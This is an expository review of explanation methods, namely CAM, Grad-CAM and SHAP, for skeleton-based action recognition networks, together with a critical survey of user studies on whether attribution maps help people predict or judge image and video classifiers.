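Aᵢⱼ is zero unless i and j are the same joint or share a bone, Eᵢⱼ is the importance of that connection, and W holds learned weights shared by all joints. For example, suppose a shoulder, an elbow and a wrist have the values 1, 2 and 3, and all the weights are 1. After one layer, the shoulder has 1 + 2 = 3, the elbow 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 and the wrist 2 + 3 = 5. After a second layer, the shoulder has 3 + 6 = 9, which includes the wrist's original 3. Between these steps, a convolution along time combines each joint's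 values from nearby frames. Many networks then average the results over all joints and frames and compute the class scores from the averages.

Because these networks mix information between joints, a joint's score may not describe that joint alone. A high value at the shoulder in a late layer may come from the wrist. Some networks also learn extra edges between distant joints, since some actions involve joints that work together but aren't connected in the skeleton. The hand's features can then contain information from the head after a single layer.

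### Activation maps on a skeleton

Class activation mapping, or CAM, is the method from which Grad-CAM developed. On a skeleton, its score for joint v at time t is

M(v, t) = Σₙ wₙ Fⁿ(v, t)

where Fⁿ is the n-th feature map of the last layer, with a value for each joint and time step, and wₙ is its weight for the class. Grad-CAM uses the average gradient in place of wₙ. If the network ends in averaging and a weighted sum, that gradient is wₙ divided by the number of cells, so apart from the ReLU the two maps are identical once software rescales them.

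Both maps show which joints supported the class and when. They can't show whether a joint mattered for its position or its speed, because the network has merged the two by the last layer.

### SHAP for joints and input types

Many skeleton networks take four inputs that describe the same movement and process each in its own branch. Position is the joint's coordinates, velocity is the change in position since the last frame, acceleration is the change in velocity, and the bone input is the joint's position relative to the joint it is attached to. A wrist at 10, 12 and 15 centimetres in three successive frames has velocities of 2 and 3 and an acceleration of 1.

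Tempel, Adde and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Human Activity Recognition with SHAP*, score each of these inputs separately. Their method, ShapGCN, estimates Shapley values with Deep SHAP, an approximation that compares the clip with a reference set, here 100 random training samples. A joint's total is the sum over the four types:

φ = φ(position) + φ(velocity) + φ(bone) + φ(acceleration)

The separate values can show, for instance, that a knee's velocity counted towards a diagnosis while its position counted against it. This detail is lost in the total, since +3 and −2 add up to 1, and averaging over frames can cancel values in the same way.

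The Shapley formula also assumes that one input can be hidden without changing the others. A wrist's position and velocity come from the same coordinates, so replacing the position but keeping the old velocity gives the model a movement that no body could make.

### Moving joints to test the maps

Pellano, Strümke and Ihlen (2024), in *From Movements to Metrics*, tested CAM and Grad-CAM on EfficientGCN-B4, a graph network that names 92.1 per cent of actions correctly for people it has not seen in training. The data were skeletons from NTU RGB+D 60, a collection of 56,880 clips of 60 everyday actions filmed with a Kinect depth camera. The researchers ranked the 25 joints by their average score over a clip, moved the top k joints by a fixed distance in random directions, and measured how far the class probability changed:

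PGI = average of |f(X) − f(X′)|, with the top k joints moved

PGU is the same quantity as PGI, but with the remaining joints moved instead. A good map should have a high PGI and a low PGU. The researchers repeated each test 50 times and combined the results for all values of k into one number. As a control, they ranked the joints at random.

CAM and Grad-CAM gave identical rankings. Pellano and colleagues report this as a finding, but it follows from the formulas above if the network ends in averaging and a weighted sum. In effect, the study tested one map against random scores. The table shows some of the detailed results from the preprint of *From Movements to Metrics*.

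| Action | Distance moved | PGI, map | PGI, random | PGU, map | PGU, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2.5 cm | 2.08 | 2.19 | 1.51 | 1.83 |
| Writing | 10 cm | 4.11 | 4.61 | 3.81 | 4.91 |
| Writing | 80 cm | 15.06 | 14.99 | 10.79 | 13.25 |
| Jumping up | 2.5 cm | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Jumping up | 80 cm | 2.28 | 5.47 | 0.94 | 1.15 |

For "writing", which the network recognised in only 174 of 272 clips, random rankings had a higher PGI than the map at every distance except 80 centimetres. Pellano and colleagues conclude that faithfulness may not be a reliable measure for this model. But the confidence intervals for PGI overlap at all six distances they tried, so the difference may be due to chance. The map did better on PGU, and the intervals don't overlap at 10, 40 and 80 centimetres. The map also beat random rankings for "checking the time", though narrowly on PGI,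 and for clapping at all distances except the largest.

"Jumping up" is the difficult case. The network recognised it in 275 of 276 clips, and small shifts hardly changed its probability, whichever joints moved. Probabilities change little when they are close to 1, so the logit might have separated the rankings better. With shifts of 80 centimetres, random rankings had more than twice the map's PGI. The choice of joints may partly explain this. Moving three neighbouring joints in a limb disturbs at most four bones, while moving three scattered joints can disturb six. If the map tends to rank neighbouring joints highly, random rankings deform the skeleton more.

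Pellano and colleagues trust stability more. They measure it by dividing the relative change in the map by the relative change in the input, so lower values are better. For "jumping up", with the input shifted by 2.5 centimetres, the map's value on the position input was 39, compared with 1,233 for a control using random scores. The control is easy to beat because it draws new scores every time. Its value also falls by about half whenever the distance doubles, simply because the divisor is larger.

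Pellano and colleagues shift a joint by the same amount in every frame, which should leave its velocity unchanged. But in the same figures, the control's stability value for velocity also halves each time the distance doubles, so the velocity input must have changed with the distance.

### Keeping the body possible

Moving joints independently soon produces a body that can't exist. If a forearm is 25 centimetres long, moving only the wrist by 80 centimetres stretches the forearm to at least 55 centimetres. Even moving the elbow and wrist 2.5 centimetres each in opposite directions can lengthen it by a fifth. The model's output may then change only because the input is strange, as it may when a grey patch covers part of a photograph.

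In their preprint, Pellano and colleagues claimed that their shifts respect the limits of the human body. In the published article, they claim only that the shifts stay within the Kinect's tracking error of 1 to 7 centimetres. This is accurate for shifts of 2.5 and 5 centimetres, but the procedure does not keep bone lengths or joint angles fixed.

A valid test would rotate a limb around a joint. Turning a 25-centimetre forearm by 20 degrees, with the hand moving along with it, shifts the wrist about 9 centimetres and keeps every bone the same length. The software must also reject angles that an elbow can't reach. The result is less specific, because the test measures the combined effect of the forearm's direction and the hand's position. LIME would also need such perturbations, which may be why Tempel, Groos and colleagues knew of no skeleton study that had used it (*Choose Your Explanation*,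 2024).

Setting a joint's coordinates to zero is no better as a way to remove it. In the NTU skeletons, the origin is at the spine, so a wrist would move inside the trunk instead of disappearing.

### Changing the network instead of the body

ShapGCN changes E, the matrix of connection importances, instead of the skeleton. In the version that Tempel and colleagues publish, only the diagonal entries are learned, one per joint, and all the others are 1. They test a joint by shrinking its diagonal entry.

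This avoids impossible bodies, but it doesn't remove the joint, because it weakens only what the joint passes to itself and not what it passes to its neighbours. In the arm example, setting the wrist's entry to nearly zero lowers the wrist's new value from 5 to 2, but the elbow still gets 6, including the wrist's 3. The test also measures an altered network instead of the one that was trained.

The researchers tried it on three NTU actions, scaling the entries by a factor they give as 35 per cent. The table shows the share of clips the network still classified correctly.

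| Action (unaltered accuracy) | Joints changed | Highest SHAP values | Lowest SHAP values | Random joints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up (97.1%) | 5 | 56.0% | 80.7% | 74.4% |
| Picking up | 10 | 54.4% | 73.4% | 29.4% |
| Reading (79.7%) | 5 | 37.1% | 48.6% | 48.3% |
| Reading | 10 | 8.6% | 31.4% | 8.9% |
| Putting on a shoe (84.5%) | 5 | 40.0% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| Putting on a shoe | 10 | 41.6% | 50.2% | 28.3% |

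Changing the five joints SHAP ranked highest did the most damage in all three actions. But for picking up and putting on a shoe, changing ten random joints did far more damage than changing SHAP's top ten, and also more than changing its bottom ten. The effect of changing several joints is therefore not just the sum of their separate effects, and a ranking of single joints can't capture that. The results support SHAP's choice of the first few joints but not its whole ranking.

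The second dataset has 557 videos of infants at risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder caused by early brain injury. Each skeleton has 29 joints, and the network judges windows of five seconds. SHAP did better on this dataset. The unaltered network detected 94.4 per cent of the positive cases. Changing the ten joints with the highest SHAP values for cerebral palsy lowered this to 37.2 per cent, while changing ten random joints lowered it to 61.2 per cent. The SHAP values were largest for the limbs and small for the head and trunk, which is plausible for infants lying on their backs.

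### SHAP against Grad-CAM

*Choose Your Explanation*, whose journal version appeared in November 2025, compares SHAP with Grad-CAM on the same two datasets, using the same test. Both networks have four input branches that merge into a main branch. The researchers computed Grad-CAM in the main branch, once after a convolution along time and once after an attention layer.

On all three NTU actions, changing the joints Grad-CAM ranked highest reduced accuracy more overall than changing those SHAP ranked highest. For the first few joints, SHAP's choices reduced accuracy at least as much, but accuracy then stopped falling after about six joints for picking up and four for putting on a shoe. For the joints ranked lowest, SHAP did better on picking up and slightly worse on the other two actions. Tempel and colleagues state that both methods beat random choice, but the results in the earlier table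 contradict this for SHAP when eight or more joints are changed, except on reading.

On the infant videos, the joints Grad-CAM selected after the convolution caused a sharp drop in performance, especially beyond four joints, while the joints SHAP selected caused a steady decline. Grad-CAM after the attention layer gave erratic results. That network's attention layer weights whole frames, so it highlights every joint in an important frame and does little to show which joint mattered. The NTU network's attention layer weights joints, and the results were smooth.

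SHAP and Grad-CAM often rank different joints as most important. At one moment as a person picked something up, SHAP gave the most weight to the head and shoulders, while Grad-CAM highlighted the left limbs. For one infant with cerebral palsy, both methods ranked the knees highest, but only when Grad-CAM used the attention layer.

Grad-CAM also gives inconsistent results across layers. The researchers correlated its values at different layers with those after the main attention layer. In the input branches, all correlations lay between −0.14 and 0.16. They take this as evidence that SHAP is better for explaining individual inputs. The low correlations show that Grad-CAM can't explain individual inputs, but not that SHAP explains them correctly. Even for the main branch's own convolution, the correlation was only 0.24 on NTU and −0.13 on the infant data, so the joints that Grad-CAM marks as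 important also depend heavily on the chosen layer.

| | Grad-CAM | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Question it can address | Which joints, and when, supported the class in a given layer? | Which inputs moved the score away from the reference average? |
| Separates position, velocity, bone and acceleration | No | Yes |
| Time, infant data | 0.35 hours | About 16 hours |
| Time, one NTU action | 0.06 hours | About 16 hours |

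The SHAP times cover five rounds of just over three hours each, because the reference set didn't fit into the graphics processor's memory at once. Tempel and colleagues say that SHAP gives the "why" and Grad-CAM the "where". This overstates what SHAP explains, because its values depend on the reference set and its main advantage, the split by input type, wasn't tested. The perturbation changes whole joints, and the researchers suspect that it favours Grad-CAM. Replacing only the velocity input for one joint would test the split more directly, though it would again make the inputs inconsistent.

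Grad-CAM, applied after a layer that has been checked, is better than SHAP for quickly finding the decisive joint and moment. *Comprehensive Assessment and Early Prediction of Gross Motor Performance in Toddlers* uses it to find the highest-scoring joint in each frame, then counts how often that joint belongs to the head, an arm or a leg. Questions about speed or posture need SHAP, which calls for more caution.

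### The state of the evidence in 2026

In *Explainable Human Activity Recognition*, a review mostly of work with wearable and household sensors, Kundu, Chen and colleagues (April 2026) find no standard way to evaluate explanations of activity recognition. They also note that many methods score moments separately and miss how an activity unfolds. They treat the ShapGCN results as confirming that SHAP is faithful, but the results with ten random joints don't support so strong a conclusion. They also accept stability as the better guide to reliability, although a method that produced the same map for every input would get the best stability score. The three skeleton studies share authors and a university, so they aren't independent confirmation either.

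Newer work scores the links between joints. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks via Memory Backtracking* (2026) compares explanation methods by having each select the same number of links across a clip. For climbing, the paper's own method selects mainly the arm and leg that support the body, while three older graph explainers tend to select most of the skeleton in a single frame. The paper's own explanation is easier to read, but this comparison relies on example pictures, and a network might really depend on one frame.

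### Errors that the map inherits

Every method here starts from the skeleton, so errors in the pose model's output can carry over into the explanation. If the pose model has swapped the left and right knees, the map may correctly show that the action network relied on the joint labelled "left knee", even though the person moved the right one.

Small errors in the estimated positions also matter, especially for velocity and acceleration. A hand moving at 30 centimetres per second travels 1 centimetre between frames at 30 frames per second. If the estimated position has an independent error of 0.5 centimetres in each frame, the velocity has an error of about 0.7 centimetres per frame and the acceleration about 1.2 centimetres per frame squared. A large SHAP value for acceleration may therefore reflect jitter in the tracking. The infant study smooths its skeletons with a median filter, which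 reduces the problem.

Even when the skeleton is correct, a joint's high attribution score doesn't show whether the joint moved correctly. *A Point Cloud Transformer for Remote Monitoring and Automated Assessment* (2026), which scores rehabilitation exercises, warns that high attribution can mark a well-used arm in one person and a compensating spine in another.

The background can still influence the action network through errors in the pose model. Suppose a desk hides the legs of people who are writing, and the pose model places their ankles in a characteristic wrong position. The action network could learn to recognise "writing" from that error, and its map would highlight the ankles. To trace the error to the desk, an engineer would have to cover the desk in the video and run both models again.

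## What attribution maps tell people about image classifiers

A map that correctly marks the water around a boat is useful only if the person looking at it draws the right conclusion. Researchers test this by giving people a task and measuring how well they perform. Müller's review covers 68 studies from 52 publications, all on still images, and 47 of the studies included a comparison without maps. Of those 47, 55 per cent found a benefit in at least some of their results, 70 per cent found no effect in some, and 30 per cent found that maps made people perform worse. The shares overlap because a study can find a benefit for some pictures and harm for others.

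These counts don't distinguish tiny effects from large ones, so they don't show how much maps help on average. The studies also vary in quality, and only 53 per cent of the 68 reported a statistical analysis of how well people performed. Müller finds that the choice of attribution method mattered surprisingly little. The task mattered a good deal, and maps helped more often when people had to judge the classifier than when they had to judge the picture.

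### Predicting what the classifier will answer

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answer for a new picture. Researchers call this simulatability. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested it with 64 people who had a technical background. Participants predicted whether a convolutional network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. Before each prediction, they saw 12 similar pictures with the network's results: six where it had found the animal, three where it had missed it, and three where it had reported one that wasn't there. Half of the participants also saw maps for these 12 pictures, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. Nobody saw a map for the photograph they were judging.

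Participants predicted whether the network would classify each photograph correctly. Those with maps were right 60.7 per cent of the time, a small gain over the 55.1 per cent for those without (p = 0.045). The network was wrong on eight of the 14 photographs, so always predicting a mistake would have scored 57.1 per cent. Showing participants the network's class scores made no significant difference.

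The benefit came almost entirely from photographs on which the network was wrong. Across all participants, the paper reports accuracy of 79.4 per cent when the network found the animal, 36.7 per cent when it missed one and 46.9 per cent when it raised a false alarm. The paper's conclusion gives 43.8 and 49.2 per cent for the two kinds of mistake, apparently for the group with maps. If the two groups were equal in size, accuracy for the group without maps on these mistakes can be calculated from these figures.

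| What the network did | Participants right, without maps | Participants right, with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Found the animal | 79% | 80% |
| Missed the animal | 30% | 44% |
| Reported an animal that wasn't there | 45% | 49% |

Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about each outcome separately, because they didn't fully balance the order of the photographs and left out cases where the network correctly reported no animal. But most of the studies in Müller's review that compared right and wrong predictions in tasks about the classifier found results in the same direction.

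Even with maps, participants did no better than chance on the photographs the network got wrong. Across both groups, participants expected the network to be right in 67.3 per cent of cases, but it was right in only 42.9 per cent. These photographs were harder than average, though. The researchers had left out pictures with very high scores, which people in pilot tests found easy to predict, and pictures near the detection threshold, which were almost unpredictable.

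Participants also listed the features they thought the network responded to. Among people who saw maps, 83.9 per cent of the features listed were things a map can mark, such as ears and legs, compared with 54.6 per cent among people who did not. People with maps mentioned background and colour less often. This shows that the maps changed what people paid attention to, but not that their new beliefs were correct. If the network had missed a horse because of poor lighting, a map marking the legs would have distracted them from the cause.

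#### One map or several

Shitole and colleagues divided 60 students into three groups and gave each group a different kind of explanation. Each student saw ten pictures that a classifier had labelled. For each picture, they also saw two versions with different parts covered, and had to choose the one that would get the higher score for the original label.

Students who saw a Grad-CAM map got 5.3 answers right on average, and those who saw a map from I-GOS, a learned-mask method, got 5.4. Guessing would give 5. A third group saw a structured attention graph, the researchers' own display of several sufficient regions, and got 8.6 right. These students were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while students who saw single maps were about equally confident either way.

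The graph had an advantage in this test because it shows the classifier's confidence for partly covered versions of the same picture, and the questions were about almost the same thing. When a student clicked on an answer, the software also highlighted the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. In a follow-up with 40 other students, scores fell significantly without this highlighting, but the graph alone still led to higher scores than either single map. The study is good evidence that a single map doesn't show people whether one region can replace another, as with the bow and the sail. It didn't test whether the graph helps people predict the classifier's answer for a different picture. Students also needed more time to read the graph.

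#### When the location isn't enough

Colin, Fel and colleagues ran three experiments for *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), in which participants predicted a classifier's answers. According to Müller, attribution maps helped when the classifier was biased and when it correctly distinguished two very similar kinds of leaf, but not when it often confused two similar species of fox. A control group saw maps of eye-catching areas, computed without using the classifier. This group predicted the classifier's answers less well than people who saw no map, so the benefit of the real maps didn't come just from having something highlighted.

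Müller suggests that maps fail in cases like the foxes because the maps look almost the same for right and wrong predictions. Fel objects that maps show where the evidence is but not what it is. He writes in his thesis that they can identify biases in simple settings but are of little use in complex ones. He was one of the researchers on the 2022 paper, so his conclusion isn't independent support for its findings.

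### How people read a map

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, offer an account of what happens in a person's head. People begin by assuming that the classifier will give the answer they would give themselves. When they see a map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and shift their belief towards the answer whose drawing it resembles more. As a formula, the probability that a person gives to answer c is

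P(c | map) = P(c) × exp(−λ(1 − s_c)) / (the same product summed over all possible answers)

P(c) is the person's belief in answer c before seeing the map. The similarity between the map and the drawing for answer c is s_c, which ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same pattern. The constant λ sets how strongly similarity counts.

Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure that a classifier will answer "boat" rather than "pier". The map has a similarity of 0.2 to their drawing for "boat" and 0.8 to their drawing for "pier". With λ = 3, these similarities give weights of 0.091 and 0.549. Multiplying the person's initial beliefs by these weights gives 0.8 × 0.091 = 0.073 for "boat" and 0.2 × 0.549 = 0.110 for "pier". Once the two products are scaled to sum to 1, the person's belief in "boat" has fallen from 80 to 40 per cent.

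To test the theory, the researchers used 89 photographs, of which the classifier ResNet-50 had misclassified 59. Participants chose which of two labels the classifier had given, the true one or an alternative. One group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and another group of 46 also saw maps. Other participants outlined the regions they thought mattered for each label, and the researchers used the average outlines as the drawings in the formula.

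When people predicted the classifier's label without a map, they chose the true label 73 per cent of the time, which fits the idea that they expect it to label images as they would. Maps made their predictions about 14 percentage points more accurate when the classifier was wrong, and about 3 points less accurate when it was right. People predicted less accurately with the map for 33 of the 89 photographs. According to the theory, an odd-looking map makes people doubt the classifier, which helps them if it has made a mistake and misleads them if it has reached the right answer from unexpected evidence.

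The formula's predictions for each photograph had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers. Much of this agreement may come from the starting beliefs, which the researchers took from the group without maps. A version of the formula that ignored the maps had significantly larger errors, so comparing maps with drawings does improve the predictions, but the 0.86 doesn't show by how much. The drawings may also be more uniform than people's real expectations, because the researchers treated outlines far from the average as a sign of inattention. For the true labels, this rule excluded 95 of 160 participants.

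The theory could also explain the fox result. People would probably outline the face for either species, so a map that highlights the face is about equally similar to both outlines and doesn't change their belief.

### Noticing mistakes

People who judge a prediction by whether the map looks sensible will tend to be reassured by a map that marks the right object, even when the label is wrong. Several studies in Müller's review found this. When maps highlighted informative areas, people inferred that the classifier was correct. In one experiment, well-placed maps made people agree with both correct and incorrect predictions. In another, maps made people agree more often with the classifier's low-confidence predictions and less often with its high-confidence ones.

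*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) is a framework for testing explanations in user studies. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. Müller reports that maps led people to accept wrong predictions. In another task, participants saw a map for each of four possible classes, labelled only by number, so they had only the maps to go by. They did better than chance overall, though not for every method when correct and incorrect predictions were counted separately. This is weak evidence that the maps help, because a person who could read the class names might do just as well without them.

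*Keypoint Counting Classifiers* (Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and colleagues, 2025) compared three classifiers with built-in explanations by having people judge their predictions. The paper's own classifier finds points on a bird that match points in example photographs, and chooses the species with the most matches. These points can be anywhere on the bird and are unrelated to the joints of a pose model. KMEx shows the most similar example with attribution maps, and PIP-Net draws boxes around matching parts. The 51 participants knew a fair amount about AI but little about birds. Each judged three randomly chosen predictions per classifier, from a set in which half were wrong.

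| Explanation | Correct predictions recognised | Wrong predictions recognised | Average of the two | Rated quality when the prediction was wrong (1 to 4) | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, boxes | 77.9% | 46.1% | 62.0% | 2.70 | 17.6% |
| KMEx, attribution maps | 85.7% | 35.5% | 60.6% | 2.50 | 41.2% |
| Matching points | 88.2% | 35.1% | 61.6% | 3.10 | 41.2% |

Random guessing would have caught half of the wrong predictions. On average, none of the explanations made people better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. People accepted about 77 per cent of the predictions with matching points, compared with 66 per cent with boxes. With matching points, they accepted more of both the correct and the wrong predictions, though the difference on wrong ones wasn't statistically significant.

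Wickstrøm and colleagues conclude that their method improves communication between people and the classifier. People rated its explanations highest, even for wrong predictions, which is a drawback if it leads them to trust those predictions. The researchers also report that people who disagreed with a prediction were more confident in their disagreement when they saw matching points. That would be useful if people disagreed with the wrong predictions, but they missed about two thirds of them. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether explanations caused the misplaced trust.

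### Finding a hidden bias

Attribution maps have worked best at revealing that a classifier relies on something it shouldn't. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an early example by Ribeiro and colleagues, who trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies using pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Participants saw ten predictions and said whether they would trust the classifier. Their trust fell after they saw explanations for the same predictions. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that the classifier was simple and its bias obvious.

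Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues made the decision more realistic by asking participants how strongly they would recommend a classifier for sale. In Müller's account of their studies from 2020 and 2022, people with maps were less likely to recommend a biased classifier and more likely to recommend a sound one. But they didn't fully reject the biased one, and the researchers concluded that maps were of limited value. Müller still counts the 2022 paper, *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, among the evidence that maps help. Both readings are defensible, because the maps improved people's judgements, but not enough for anyone to rely on them when deciding whether to release a classifier.

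Whether the maps helped also depended on the type of fault. They led to more realistic judgements when the classifier had learned a misleading association, such as snow with wolves, but not when the training labels were wrong, the pictures were unlike the training data or the researchers had replaced learned weights with random ones. In those cases, participants tended to ignore the maps and go by the predicted labels. Software can easily measure how much a map changes when the weights are randomised, as in the sanity checks described earlier, but people who see only the resulting map may not notice that anything is wrong.

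The choice of attribution method mattered more for detecting whether a network relied on an artefact in the data than it did for most tasks. Achtibat and colleagues (2023) found that people could detect this with Grad-CAM but did no better than chance with Integrated Gradients. Maps were also less useful for showing that a network did not rely on the artefact. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, who introduced TCAV, found in a 2018 study that people could not always tell from maps whether a network had used the picture or a caption printed on it.

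In interviews, professional developers said that maps helped them form and test ideas about what a model was using. But the same research found that after seeing a few suspicious maps, developers sometimes settled on one explanation and stopped looking for other faults. They also tended to assume that features marked in correct predictions were relevant and those marked in wrong predictions were not. A classifier that relies on a source tag gets many pictures right because of the tag, so this assumption would lead a developer to mistake the tag for a relevant feature.

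### Making better decisions about pictures

Attribution maps have been much less useful for helping people classify pictures themselves. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) asked participants whether photographs from ImageNet matched a given label. According to Müller, maps didn't improve participants' accuracy, and people with expertise in AI benefited no more than others. The maps also had no overall effect on accuracy with harder pictures of dog breeds, and they made people less accurate on pictures altered to fool the classifier. Attribution maps were no more useful than maps of eye-catching areas computed without the classifier. Similar example pictures helped more than either kind of map.

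Specialists haven't benefited much either. Maps usually didn't improve diagnoses from medical images, and they didn't help experts find mines in sonar images. In a 2019 study by Sayres and colleagues, maps made doctors more accurate when a disease was present but also led them to see disease in normal images. A map's appearance can matter too. In a study of bone fractures, more experienced radiologists did better with finely detailed maps than with coarse ones. Less experienced radiologists did better with ordinary colour scales than with maps that used red and blue to mark the presence or absence of a fracture.

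Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked people to estimate someone's age from a photograph of their face, and accuracy was about the same whether people saw real attribution maps, distorted maps or no maps. People already know that wrinkles are a sign of age, and a map can't help them with the difficult part, which is converting wrinkles into a number of years.

Maps helped in two studies that used them to teach. Participants learned to distinguish similar categories with maps as feedback, and did better in a later test. In another study, maps from one of three methods helped experienced chess players. Maps from the other two methods highlighted too few or too many positions and made the players' moves worse.

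Müller explains this pattern by arguing that a map shows where something is, so it helps people who don't know where to look, provided they can recognise what they find there. This accounts for the results with faces, foxes and new categories. However, Müller worked out what each task required after the studies were done, and acknowledges that such judgements are open to interpretation. A separate experiment by Müller and colleagues on visual quality control provides a more direct test, although it used simulated maps. Participants had to find faults in images, so location was essential, and those given misplaced highlights performed worse than people with no highlights.

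A practical test of attribution maps as an aid is whether people using a classifier and its maps do better than the classifier alone. In most studies that made this comparison, people did no better or the results were mixed. A few studies found a gain, but it's hard to attribute to the maps because similar gains appeared without maps or with deliberately uninformative ones.

### Recognising and rating explanations

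Many studies measure what people think of an explanation instead of what they can do with it. Müller's review leaves out such ratings because they often diverge from performance. Maps frequently raise people's stated trust in a classifier without improving their decisions. In the study by Wickstrøm and colleagues, for example, people preferred maps and matching points to boxes, although all three explanations led to about the same accuracy.

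*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) combines an attribution map with named concepts, such as "yellow beak", to show what the classifier detected as well as where. A language model proposes visual attributes for each class, segmentation software finds them in pictures, and the method then identifies the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to each attribute. The user test falls between a rating and a practical task. In it, 58 people saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the best match from five concepts of the same class, each illustrated with example segments.

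| Method | Correct matches | Concepts people could recognise |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% |
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% |

Participants made more correct matches with ConEx than with ACE and MCD, two earlier methods that find concepts automatically, and the differences were statistically significant. Guessing would give 20 per cent correct matches. The results show that ConEx produces more coherent concepts, but participants didn't have to predict the classifier's answer, judge whether it was right or compare ConEx with an ordinary attribution map.

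ConEx may also hide the faults that maps are best at revealing, because of how it chooses its concepts. A language model asked to describe horses is unlikely to list a source tag in the corner of the photograph. A faithful explanation has to include any misleading association that the classifier relies on, but Elisha and colleagues count it as a strength that their maps exclude such associations. ConEx would be a poor choice for checking a classifier for unknown biases unless an engineer also looked at an ordinary map.

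Combining location with concept is still promising. Müller found that such combinations were more helpful than standard maps in every study that compared the two. Most of these comparisons came from researchers introducing a new method, and Müller cautions that such researchers tend to design their studies to bring out the method's advantages.

### Whether automatic scores predict usefulness

Fourteen of the 68 studies in Müller's review also compared people's performance with automatic scores, and the two typically did not match. Colin, Fel and colleagues found this mismatch for scores of faithfulness, and Nguyen and colleagues found it for scores of overlap with the regions that people consider important.

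Elisha and colleagues suggest that faithful explanations may also be easier to understand, since ConEx came first in both their automatic tests and their user study. Of the other two methods, MCD did better than ACE on concept versions of both insertion (48.2 against 44.9) and deletion (9.6 against 10.8) for the network in the user study, but people matched MCD's concepts correctly much less often than ACE's. Three methods are too few to establish a relation in either direction.

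The scores may still measure faithfulness even when they don't predict how well people perform with the maps. In several studies, even badly distorted maps hardly changed people's performance. If a task doesn't depend on the map, no measure of the map's quality can predict the results. A faithful map can also be useless, for example when it marks the face for both of the fox species a user is trying to tell apart, and a convincing map can lead people to accept a classifier's mistake. Developers therefore need automatic tests to check whether a map reflects the classifier, and a user study with the intended task to check whether it helps people.

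### Replacing participants with a model

User studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried to simulate the participants. Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict outcomes from explanations, as a person would. According to Yang and colleagues, Chen's team compared the model's predictions with real users' answers only in broad terms. The predictions of an earlier model for the same purpose, also from 2021, correlated only weakly with people's answers. Yang and colleagues also object that such models are black boxes too, so nobody knows whether they will still behave like people when the pictures or explanations change.

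Yang and colleagues' own formula is easier to inspect and follows people's answers more closely, including on photographs where the map made people less accurate. But it still needs one group of people to guess the classifier's answers without maps and another to outline the important regions, which took 178 people after exclusions. With this information, researchers can use the formula to screen new maps for the same photographs and choose which to test on people. Yang and colleagues suggest that software might eventually produce the outlines.

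A language model that accepts images could replace a participant more directly, by answering the same questions about the photographs and maps. To be a good substitute, it would have to make the same mistakes as people. The participants in Alqaraawi and colleagues' study greatly overestimated the network, so a language model that judged it more accurately would make the maps seem less necessary than they are. One that detected every odd detail in a map would make the maps seem more helpful than they are. Researchers could check for both problems by comparing the language model's answers with people's for each photograph, with and without maps. Similar average accuracy wouldn't be enough, since the model and people could be wrong about different photographs.

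## What explanations tell people about activity and movement models

All 68 studies in Müller's review used still images. With a video, people also have to find the moment that matters, so an explanation can save them from searching or direct them to the wrong moment. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020) reports a controlled experiment in which both could happen.

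### Accurate, inaccurate and missing explanations

Participants answered 20 yes-or-no questions about cooking videos, such as whether the person cut the orange on the plate. They could play the video as often as they liked, and they saw the correct answer after each response. The researchers recruited 160 online workers, 40 for each of four versions of the system, and kept 156 after quality checks.

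One group had only the video player. A second group also saw the system's answers, which were right for 16 of the 20 questions. A third group saw the same answers with the system's explanations. The explanations marked the relevant segments under the video's progress bar, gave a score for each action, object and place detected there, and listed the three most likely combinations. The fourth group saw the same answers with explanations the system had generated for other questions. The researchers checked that none of these explanations happened to be helpful.

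| Comparison | Errors | Time per question | Agreement with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate explanations against answers only | Fewer | Shorter | Higher |
| Accurate explanations against video only | Fewer | Shorter | – |
| Inaccurate explanations against answers only | More | Shorter | Lower |
| Inaccurate explanations against video only | More | No significant difference | – |
| Answers only against video only | No significant difference | No significant difference | – |

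People given inaccurate explanations did worse than people given no explanations, and worse than people with no AI. The system's answers significantly improved performance only when they came with accurate explanations. The paper shows the group averages only in charts, so the direction of these effects is clearer than their size.

The differences that Nourani and colleagues report don't establish their suggestion that accurate explanations helped people recognise the system's mistakes. Each question had only two possible answers, so someone who gets 17 of 20 right and agrees with the system 17 times must have accepted 15 of its 16 correct answers and 2 of its 4 wrong ones. With accurate explanations, accuracy and agreement both rose, so people accepted more of the system's correct answers. They caught more of its mistakes only if accuracy rose by more than agreement did. With inaccurate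 explanations, both fell, so people rejected more of the system's correct answers.

The researchers attribute these rejections to lost trust and perhaps to reduced effort. The segments may also have misled people directly. A participant who was asked about cutting an orange might jump to the marked segment, see a person washing a carrot, and answer "no" without having any opinion of the system. Showing the misplaced segments without the system's answers would help to separate this effect from the causes the researchers propose.

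The inaccurate explanations also looked wrong, and participants rated them less useful. The experiment therefore didn't test explanations that misrepresent a system but look convincing, which people would be less likely to question.

### Explanations that stop at the labels

The system's first layer, a convolutional network, assigned labels such as "cut", "orange" and "plate" to each frame. The second layer, a probabilistic model, used how labels follow one another over time to estimate which were correct, then produced the answers and explanations. According to the paper, the second layer reduced the share of wrong labels from 13.9 to 12.0 per cent.

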